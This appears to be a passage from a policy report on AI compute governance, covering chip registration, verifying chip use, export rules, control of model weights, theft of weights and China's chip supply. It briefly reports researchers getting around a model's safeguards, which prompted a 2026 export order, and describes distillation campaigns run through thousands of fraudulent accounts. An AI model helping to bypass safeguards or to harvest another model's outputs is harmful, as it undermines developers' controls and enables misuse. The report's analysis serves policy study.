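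Rahman adds ordinary intelligence work, especially tracing money, to the list. A large operation would have to buy millions or even billions of dollars' worth of chips, and money-laundering investigators already know the trick of splitting orders into small amounts. No single measure on the list would defeat a determined state.

### Who would have to register

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly to leave hobbyists alone. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any individual would spend but within reach of a university department or a medium-sized company.

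Rahman rates the burden of the memory limit as low, because research workstations with four to eight processors, and servers with eight H100s, would fall below it. This is true of the H100, but eight of the newer processors in Nvidia's GB200 systems would exceed both the memory and speed limits. By Rahman's own figures, each has 192 gigabytes of memory and more than twice the H100's speed. Replacing one old server with a new one could therefore require a laboratory to register. Rahman also writes that only clusters with at least 4,000 gigabytes would have to register, which contradicts the proposed limit of 1,280 gigabytes.

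The burden depends mostly on what follows registration. Listing a few dozen chips and updating the list every three months would take little work. Under the treaty, however, a university might have to move its chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too burdensome, since many organisations already rent computing this way.

Training above 10^22 FLOP would be much harder for the university, which would have to show its code and data to the international body, obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and use only methods on an approved list. By design, researchers could not study new training methods at this scale. A hospital training a model on patient records would have to give outside staff supervised access to them, although the treaty allows exceptions for medical technology.

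Better training methods would force this threshold down too. If they improved threefold each year, the threshold would fall from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason for restricting research as well as hardware.

Such a low threshold makes sense only as part of a ban. A government that wants to oversee leading developers could require registration at 10,000 H100s, a size that intelligence services can probably detect. At 2025 prices those chips would cost more than $300 million, so few universities or ordinary firms would have to register. That threshold would miss training spread over small sites, but few companies would go to so much trouble to avoid registering if the law let them train the model anyway.

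## Checking what the chips are being used for

A registry entry for 10,000 H100s in Osaka gives their owner, location and serial numbers, which stay the same whatever the chips are used for. Their operator can use the same servers to train a language model this month, answer customers' questions next month and rank advertisements after that, changing the software each time without moving any machines.

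The difference matters in law because the EU and California count training compute and mostly leave inference out, while the US rule of November 2026 exempts systems that only recommend products or content. An official applying these rules needs to know what a cluster is being used for, preferably without reading the customer's code, data or model.

### What an observer can measure

| Measurement | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
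|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours of use | The most computation a job can have used | Whether the job was training, inference or something else |
| Power use over time | The rough size of the job, and whether the load is steady | Whether a steady load is AI training or a scientific simulation |
| Volume of traffic between chips | Whether many chips are working on one task | What the task is |
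| Activity inside the chip, such as the share of multiply-accumulate operations | Whether the arithmetic looks like AI | Which kind of AI system it is |

The number of chips a customer rents, and for how long, limits how much computation it can do. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days can't do more than 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, even with 8-bit numbers and perfect utilisation, so an accurate rental record rules out a training run at California's threshold of 10^26. Ten times as many chips could reach the threshold, but the rental record would not show whether the customer had used them for training.

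Training usually keeps power use high day and night, while demand for a public service tends to follow its users' waking hours. Ansari cites BLOOM, a language model that used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, roughly what 110 H100s draw. Climate models, molecular simulations and jobs that generate synthetic text can run just as steadily. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as training.

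Traffic between chips can sometimes distinguish training from inference. When several copies of a 100-billion-parameter model train together, each copy has to share about 200 gigabytes of corrections after every step, at 16 bits per number. A copy serving customers at 1,000 tokens a second sends out only a few kilobytes per second. The difference is less clear for a model too large for one server, because its servers must exchange a lot of data even during inference. It is also less clear when developers train a model on its own attempts at problems, because the chips may spend most of their time generating text.

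Software can combine these measurements. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on data such as records from an MIT computing cluster identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on customers who disguise their work. Accuracy also falls when a customer spreads training over several providers.

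A classifier that is 95% accurate would still produce many false alarms if the prohibited use is rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were prohibited training runs, a classifier that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job would flag 95 of the prohibited runs and 495 of the others, so 84% of its alarms would be false. Its output could help an official decide where to look first, but it would be weak grounds for a penalty.

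### Records that cloud companies already keep

Cloud companies record how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, for billing. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment submitted to BIS, Heim and Egan (2023) argued that these records and the company's ability to cut off a customer at any time make rented chips easier to control than sold ones. They therefore opposed a general ban on large rentals to China, and recommended blocking companies on the US trade blacklist and monitoring the others.

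This check is cheap, and billing records show the scale of a customer's work without revealing its content. Ansari rates the check as deployable now. But the government has to trust the cloud company, which may not want to lose a large customer.

Heim and Egan proposed a partial solution to the problem of customers spreading their work over several providers. Providers would compare customer lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without disclosing the rest. This could reveal that the Chinese developer renting 750 H100s from each of ten data centres had 7,500 in total, if all ten took part and the developer rented under a name they could match.

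Inference is harder to follow this way. Large training runs involve a few customers with long contracts, but inference reaches a provider as a huge number of short requests, many of them sent by programs. Inspecting individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than counting chip-hours does. Ansari's later survey rates 20 mechanisms for governing inference and finds that 15 have a technical basis already in commercial use. It rates none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, although a second person re-rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed on five.

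### Six layers of verification

Cloud records are of little use between rival states if each government can control its own providers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, examine how such states could check each other's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. They divide the problem into four checks:

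- The developer produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims.
- Those models, and their data and code, have the properties the agreement requires.
- No undeclared work ran in the known data centres.
- Nobody has hidden a data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

They propose six layers of verification and think each could do all four checks if states built it fully. The table combines their assessment with what each layer would have to collect.

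| Layer | What the states must trust | Main cost | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip's design and its manufacturer | New designs, and possibly replacing old chips | Detailed logs of the chip's work | Some features exist, but verification needs research |
| Network taps | The taps and the computers that analyse their data | Building, vetting and installing both | Model and data passing between chips | Needs research |
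| Power and other sensors, with re-running of jobs | The sensors and the computers that repeat the work | A separate secured cluster, plus sensors | Code, training data and weights | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees' willingness to report | Low | Whatever an employee discloses | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Interviewers' ability to notice lies | Low | Trade secrets the staff know | Could start soon |
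| National intelligence | The agency's evidence, which others can't easily check | Mostly existing agencies | Anything the agency obtains | In use for other purposes |

Some of the layers share weak points, although Baker and colleagues call them largely independent. Taps and sensors depend on a secured cluster that neither state can tamper with. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could fail in a country whose engineers are loyal to the project or afraid to speak. In their working paper, which draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until researchers solve a long list of problems.

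### Re-running a sample of declared work

So that an inspector can check a training run, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the code and data it used in between. The inspector picks some intervals at random. For each one, a secured cluster loads the weights from the start of the interval, repeats the training and compares the result with the weights the developer saved at the end.

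If a fraction f of the intervals is false and the inspector re-runs n of them, then:

chance of picking at least one false interval = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the intervals in a developer's record of a training run are false, a verifier who re-runs 60 intervals chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. If the run was divided into 10,000 equal intervals, those 60 make up 0.6% of the computation. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, 200 H100s at 40% utilisation could repeat them in about nine days.

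Even when the developer is honest, a re-run may not match the original exactly, because chips round their results and may add the same numbers in a different order. The inspector must therefore accept small differences, which gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat. Baker and colleagues also say that recognising code or data designed to pass the check is an unsolved problem.

Re-running checks only the work the developer declared. To find undeclared work, an inspector has to compare the declared total with how much the site could have computed. Power meters and other sensors help to estimate this. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s do 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If the developer declared that total but the chips actually ran at 50%, another 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP went undeclared, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. To notice a gap of that size, the inspector would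 have to know the efficiency of the declared job quite precisely. Baker and colleagues also treat estimating how much a site could have computed as an open problem.

### Network taps and limits built into chips

A network tap intercepts the data that chips exchange, and a secured cluster checks that data against the declared work. Because the tap captures the content of the traffic, it can distinguish jobs that produce the same volume. Capturing content also makes this one of the most intrusive checks, so both sides would have to examine the device and confirm that only the result of the check leaves the secured cluster. Engineers could add some kinds of tap to existing data centres, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

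A limit built into the chip would restrict use directly. With offline licensing, a chip works only while it has an allowance that hasn't run out, and the owner can load a new licence without keeping the chip connected to a network. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which security blocks spread across the chip each control a piece of essential circuitry. The chip generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs a licence containing it, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. Each block checks the signature against a key that the manufacturer stored permanently in the chip. The allowance then falls with each authorised computation, and the chip stops when the allowance reaches zero.

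Ten thousand such blocks would take at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Using many blocks provides redundancy, but they are physically exposed across the chip's surface. Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors every instruction and all data entering or leaving the AI chip. The enclosure is easier to protect, but the processor becomes a single point of failure, and its effect on the chip's speed is unknown.

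H100s already have counters for operations, memory use and traffic, which would be the cheapest starting point. Nvidia built the counters for debugging, so Ansari recommends them only where the chip's owner cooperates.

A licence based on a count of operations limits how much computing a chip does, but not its purpose. An allowance of 3 × 10^21 FLOP would last one H100 about 90 days at 40% utilisation, whether it trained a model or ranked products. The authority could require evidence of how the chip was used before renewing the licence, but it would need one of the other checks to get that evidence.

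Fixed groups, in which each chip would exchange data at full speed only with partners chosen in advance, come closer to separating training from inference. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run a 1-terabyte model, but thousands of chips in separate groups would be slow at training one together. Developers could still use the groups to generate data or run experiments. Rahman's work on distributed training also suggests that slow links make a large run more expensive but don't prevent it.

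The main political obstacle is that whoever issues the licences could switch off another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, but buyers outside the United States might still prefer chips without the feature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such limits, and that it would then take four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

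### Inspectors and employees

An inspector in a server hall can compare serial numbers with a registry and examine the cabling, but can't see which job is running. Visits become more useful when the servers or monitoring devices are in sealed enclosures. Ansari argues that the seals only need to reveal tampering, as in nuclear inspections, since no enclosure will stop a determined state.

Inspectors can ask staff what the machines were used for. If engineers on the same project give different accounts of its size, dates or purpose, inspectors have a reason to look further. Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple, but interviews are less useful when the people involved can lie well. Better lie detection might help, although governments could abuse the technology.

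### The exemption for recommender systems

Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on use could let American companies sell chips that broad export controls now block. The November 2026 rule already makes one distinction by use, waiving the limit on remote access for a "commercial recommender system". WilmerHale quotes the rule's definition of this as a tool "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to choose or rank what a company shows its users, such as goods for sale or videos. The tool must do so based on user behaviour, transaction history or item attributes, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS waives the limit because, it says, these systems "do not pose the same national security threat".

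A Chinese online retailer might rent 2,000 H100s in Japan to choose which products its app shows. The chips would have 31.6 million aggregate TPP, well above the limit of 12 million. According to Katten, the server's supplier can still ship them without a licence if it files certain information with BIS, including the customer, the aggregate TPP and the diligence it performed. The same shipment to Malaysia could still need the separate country licence.

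The exemption depends on what the system produces, so even an enormous ranking model qualifies. A harmless shopping app loses the exemption if it also writes a sentence explaining each suggestion, because it is then generating new text.

Evidence of training would not refute the retailer's claim. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) notes that recommender systems are trained on consumers' preferences. A retailer may retrain its system often as people buy new things, and the classifiers with 95% accuracy could flag the retraining every time.

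Comparing the chips' activity with the app's would give better evidence. If the chips are recommending products, requests should rise and fall with the number of shoppers, and each answer should be a short list of products or scores. The data centre could measure the timing and size of these messages without reading them. Many recommenders also spend much of their time looking up entries in very large tables, which uses a lot of memory and little arithmetic, although some newer ones use the same Transformer design as language models.

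Evidence against the claim would include long outputs, weeks of full load unrelated to shopping, or far more chips than the app's traffic could need. Some of these have innocent explanations, such as retraining on several years of purchases. The most direct test would be to re-run a sample of the retailer's jobs in a secured environment and see whether they produce rankings or text. The filing that Katten describes includes no such test, so BIS would mostly rely on the supplier's paperwork.

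The "exclusively" condition is especially hard to verify. If the retailer used 100 of its 2,000 chips for a chatbot, those chips, rented alone, would total 1.6 million TPP, far below the limit. But WilmerHale describes the exemption as applying when the data centre provides computing power *only* for a recommender system, so the chatbot could bring all 2,000 chips back under the licence requirement. A change affecting 5% of the chips could easily go unnoticed in the power data. This matters for a company like ByteDance, which recommends videos and also develops language models.

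The rule is also unclear about data centres that already serve recommender systems. Katten points out that the rule's introduction gives them 90 days before they need a licence. But the summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the licence requirement will not apply to these systems. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

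### When the use changes

A year later, the retailer moves 1,000 of the chips from ranking products to training a language model. Together those chips have 15.8 million TPP, so the new use needs a licence. The duty to get one applies to whoever has the chips, even someone who took no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company that bought the Japanese data centre in the meantime would therefore have that duty.

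Legal 500 says the supplier may also have duties if it learns of the change, but the supplier is unlikely to find out. The data-centre operator is better placed to find out, although an operator that rents out whole machines may not see the software on them. Katten recommends that operators have customers state their intended uses, including any model training, and that their contracts include rights to audit, suspend and terminate.

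With those rights, the operator could record the retailer's normal pattern of power, traffic and requests in the first few weeks and ask about any later changes. Spotting a change should be easier than identifying an unknown job, though a new version of the ranking software might cause a false alarm. If the retailer's answers were unsatisfactory, the operator could cut it off the same day, but that would not recover a language model the retailer had already trained and downloaded.

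## Control of model weights

Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place and unchanged, so the owner may never notice. The copy can then be copied again, and no authority can be sure of having found them all. By contrast, when a smuggler moves a server from Malaysia to Shenzhen, an inspector in Malaysia can find an empty rack.

Using a stolen model also takes far less hardware than training one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Holding them in memory takes eleven H100s, so in practice an operator would use two eight-chip servers. Meta also published an 8-bit version of about 405 gigabytes that runs on one such server. Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100s, so running a copy takes about 1/2,000 to 1/1,000 as many chips.

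The ratio of chips used for training to chips needed to run one copy is smaller for a model that took less compute to train. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and the model's 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. One server with eight of Nvidia's China-market H20s has 768 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model. Chip controls still limit how many people someone who stole the weights could serve, but they can hardly prevent a small group from running one copy.

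### Classification 4E091

The US government has tried once to license weights as a class of goods. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, better known for its caps on chips per country, created export classification 4E091 for the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, BIS regarded training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

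An exporter would have needed a licence for every destination, with an exception for the 18 close allies that the rule favoured. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) sets out the conditions. A Japanese company could have received an American model's weights if it promised not to pass them on without permission and stored them in a facility that met BIS's security requirements. BIS would normally have refused a licence for a company headquartered in India.

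The rule also covered weights produced abroad on chips subject to American export controls. A British developer that trained a large model on H100s in London could have needed permission from the US government to send the weights to Brazil. If the American subsidiary of a company from outside the allied group rented chips from a cloud company to train a model above the threshold, the cloud company had to ask whether the subsidiary planned to export the weights.

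Published weights were exempt because BIS generally doesn't control software and technology that anyone can obtain. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since a buyer denied a closed model could download a better one for free. The control would therefore have narrowed whenever a developer in any country released a new best open model, even without US officials' agreement.

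BIS never enforced these controls. It abandoned the Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply (WilmerHale, *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused*, 2025). Holland & Knight notes that the November 2026 rule removed 4E091 and the provision on weights produced abroad. Nobody therefore knows whether exporters would have classified their models honestly or how BIS would have compared a closed model with an open one.

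### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

Between those two decisions, the Commerce Department restricted two finished models by letter. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which it offered to a smaller group, is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Someone who got around Fable's safeguards might therefore gain some of the hacking abilities Anthropic had reserved for Mythos users.

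On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter, in which he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered "deemed exports", the legal term for releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

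The order concerned foreigners, but Americans lost access as well. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The company said publicly that it could not block only foreign users at short notice, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

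The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, as Anthropic confirmed in a later statement summarised by MLex (2026). Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that at least one security researcher who saw the work also disputed that it was a "jailbreak". Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says the government never raised this.

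Lutnick's letter cited two legal powers. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert quoted in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never used this power before. The second was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

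Both powers concern exports, but the weights had not moved. Customers sent prompts to Anthropic's servers and received answers. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code, and Mondaq notes that those opinions were still on the BIS website. Even 4E091 had controlled only the transfer of weights. The second power is also weak because the regulation is tied to particular countries, yet Lutnick used it to restrict Canadians and Germans too. The public evidence about the models' hacking abilities made it reasonable to fear misuse by foreign intelligence services, but that fear is a poor justification for a worldwide ban.

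Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government then withdrew it in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 and allowed Anthropic's foreign staff back (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). On 30 June he wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively. Fable 5 returned worldwide, while Mythos 5 was at first cleared only for American organisations.

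The government was able to stop the models in one evening because an American company held the weights and obeyed. It could not have done so if Anthropic had published the weights or a thief had run a copy abroad. The legal question is still open, and a company with less to lose might test it in court. BIS could give the control a firmer legal basis by publishing the technical characteristics that make a model dangerous enough to need a licence. Mondaq suggests it could do this through an existing temporary category for newly controlled items.

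### Protecting weights from theft

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual scale for the security of weights. It lists 38 ways of stealing weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting an unknown software flaw, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Resources RAND assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
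| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, in a routine operation | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states, as a top priority | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies. In the shorter term, it advised keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely controlled systems and giving fewer people access. This is awkward for a laboratory because its researchers work with the weights every day and its customers want fast answers from data centres on several continents.

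Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company said the standard should protect the weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, but excluded the most capable states and sophisticated insiders. That is close to RAND's level 3, except in its protection against insiders. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's scale and recommends level 2 for some dangerous capabilities and level 4 for models that could automate AI research. These are targets for the industry, which laboratories may not meet. Outsiders mostly have to rely on a laboratory's own statements about its security.

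One of Anthropic's measures limits outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights, so that a file this large takes longer to steal. At 10 gigabits a second, 810 gigabytes would leave a data centre in 11 minutes. At 10 megabits a second, the transfer would take seven and a half days, which would give the security team time to notice. Answers to customers need little bandwidth because they are short pieces of text. The limit doesn't help against an employee who can remove a drive.

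The best-documented losses of weights were leaks by people who had legitimate access. Meta gave its first LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked one of Mistral's models. Other known thefts were of technical information rather than weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum and took details about OpenAI's technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers. No state is confirmed to have stolen a leading model's weights, but this is weak reassurance because a successful copy might leave no trace and a company has reasons to keep quiet.

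### Distillation

A rival can obtain some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, through distillation. The rival sends the model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. If the answers include the reasoning steps, the new model can learn those too. Developers routinely distil their own models, but distilling a competitor's usually breaks the terms of service.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, its account of the campaigns, reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses and other data about the requests. That month OpenAI told the House select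 committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models, and Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning but did not name a culprit.

The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment on Anthropic's figures. DeepSeek had answered a similar accusation in September 2025, in material published with its *Nature* paper on the R1 model. It said that the base model's training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that it had not included those answers deliberately. That response concerns an older model and does not address the accounts Anthropic described. Anthropic has not published the logs that would let outsiders check its attribution.

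The 16 million answers could not replace pre-training. If they averaged 2,000 tokens each, a guess that is high for short replies and low for long reasoning, they would total 32 billion tokens, and DeepSeek's share would be only 300 million. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 500 times the total. The answers could still be valuable in the later stages of training, when a developer teaches a model to write software or use tools and good examples are expensive to produce.

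Chip controls barely affect that later stage. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters, the same number as DeepSeek-V3, on 32 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10^21 FLOP (6 × 37 billion × 32 billion), which a thousand H100s could do in five hours.

To limit distillation, laboratories can check customers' identities, hide the model's reasoning and look for accounts that send similar prompts in bulk. Each measure inconveniences honest customers, and a distiller can spread its requests over more accounts. A licence requirement for foreign access, like the one in June 2026, would give the government a stronger tool, but that order shut out every customer to reach a few.

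### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up control over them. It can't withdraw a dangerous version or cut off a user, and users can remove the safeguards with a small amount of further training. If someone discovers a year later that the model helps with a serious cyberattack, the developer can release a safer version, but people who have copies of the old one can keep using and sharing it.

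There are good reasons to publish the weights anyway. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to an outside company. Researchers can examine the weights and repeat each other's experiments, which they can't do with a service that changes without notice. Small companies can build products without paying one of a few large suppliers, and governments can avoid depending on a foreign one. The order to Anthropic made this last argument much stronger, because businesses all over the world lost a tool in one evening over a dispute in Washington. Anyone running downloaded weights would have kept working.

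In 2024 the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, weighed these benefits in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* and advised against restricting open models. It recommended that the government monitor them and prepare to act if the evidence of danger grew. Its test was marginal risk, meaning the harm a model makes possible beyond the harm people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. By that test, publishing a model slightly better than the existing open ones adds little danger.

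The test is harder to apply to a series of releases. Each model can pass because it is only slightly more capable than the last, although the series as a whole may make a dangerous ability available to everyone. Keeping a model closed also gives defenders time. A laboratory that finds its model can discover serious software flaws can first offer it to the companies that maintain the software, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Their time depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months in October 2025, which is enough to repair some urgent flaws but far too short to replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations.

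An American ban on publishing model weights would bind only developers subject to American law. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published models that compete with many closed ones, and users who lost access to American open models would probably switch to theirs. The case for a ban is therefore weak while comparable foreign weights are free to download. It would be stronger for a model that is well ahead of every open one and has a specific dangerous ability, because withholding its weights would keep that ability from people who could not get it elsewhere.

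## What export controls have done to China's computing supply and its models

Four years after the United States began restricting AI chips, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish models that compete with many closed American ones. The controls may have failed, or these companies might be further ahead without them. The controls directly affect the supply of chips, so any assessment has to start there.

### Where the computing power comes from

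ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese companies had obtained or could use, mostly as of the end of 2025. It compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers and arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports up to October 2023, mainly A100s, A800s and H800s | 218,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 for all legal imports |
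| Later legal imports, mainly H20s | 245,000 | (included above) |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the low ends to the sum of the high ends, which is too wide for a 90% range unless all the estimates are wrong in the same direction. But the largest item, rented chips, is also the least certain. ChinaTalk guessed the size of known projects, such as a cluster in Malaysia linked to ByteDance and Oracle, and then added an allowance for unreported ones. Using Epoch AI's median for smuggling, 660,000, would raise the total to about 3 million.

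Some chips could belong in either of two rows. If the chips missing from Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed went to China, they count as smuggled, but if they stayed in Southeast Asia and serve Chinese customers, they count as rented. Comparisons with other countries also depend on how rented chips are classified. Epoch AI assigns them to the cloud company that owns them, so it counts a chip that Oracle rents to ByteDance as American, while ChinaTalk counts it as Chinese.

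The total also leaves out the smallest Chinese designers, counts several others only up to mid-2025, and does not subtract chips that have broken down. Measuring by speed also undervalues the H20. Chinese buyers got about 1.5 million H20s, which equal only 224,000 H100s in speed but nearly 1.8 million in memory bandwidth, which often matters more for generating text.

The delay in signals between China and the data centre is a weak reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk cites it. During training, the chips mainly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and the developer only has to send in the data and collect the weights.

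A companion article in ChinaTalk estimated how much computing China's AI industry needs and also reached about 2.8 million. Its author calls this method less precise. Two estimates with such wide margins could easily agree by chance.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled or rented chips. That is about 1 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's estimate for legal imports and Huawei's chips is close, at 1.2 million, but most of its numbers come from Epoch AI. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China. Chips that reached China through other countries may explain part of the difference between the 5% and 10% figures.

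A more independent figure, from the research firm Trivium China (2026), puts Inner Mongolia's AI computing power at 277 × 10^18 operations a second, about 17% of the national total. On that basis, the whole country would have the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, or half that if it refers to 8-bit ones. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China is 1.8 million.

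### What 2026 added

Licensed imports could have changed this balance. The 879,000 chips that BIS approved for China by May would have matched Huawei's entire 2026 output, but few arrived. Nvidia said in its second-quarter results that it had begun shipping small batches of H200s to the region, and that they brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

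Yet the market research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped in China in the first half of the year, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and 572,000 from Huawei. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays the figures from Reuters. The Nvidia chips would add about 100,000 H100-equivalents if all were H20s, and 678,000 if all were H200s. Nvidia's statement suggests that most were weaker chips, but the count alone is not enough to determine how much computing power China gained.

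Huawei's head, Eric Xu, says its Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China. IDC's count contradicts him, although Huawei concedes that Nvidia's share is hard to measure.

Smuggling and renting are harder still to estimate for 2026. Prosecutions may have closed some smuggling routes, and the limit on remote access came into force only in November. Only Huawei's production has a detailed estimate for the year. In a study of whether the company can catch up with Nvidia, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would equal 880,000 H100s, against 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, though it could be as high as 6% within Epoch AI's range of uncertainty.

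### SMIC, and the dies from TSMC

Many of Huawei's chips have contained foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its leading chip in 2025, found processor dies made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Counting these chips as Chinese therefore overstates what China can make for itself.

The US had put Huawei on its trade blacklist in 2019, so TSMC could not knowingly make AI dies for the company without permission, and intermediaries had to place the orders. A foundry sees the design and the customer's name, but a customer that conceals the real buyer can look like any other chip designer.

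BIS now makes manufacturers bear more of the risk. A foundry or packaging firm has to presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips for data centres. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". Which ways remain depends on where the designer and its ultimate parent are based. If none is available, the manufacturer needs a licence to hand over the chips, wherever they are going. BIS (2026) announced the rule as a measure on remote access and did not mention these duties.

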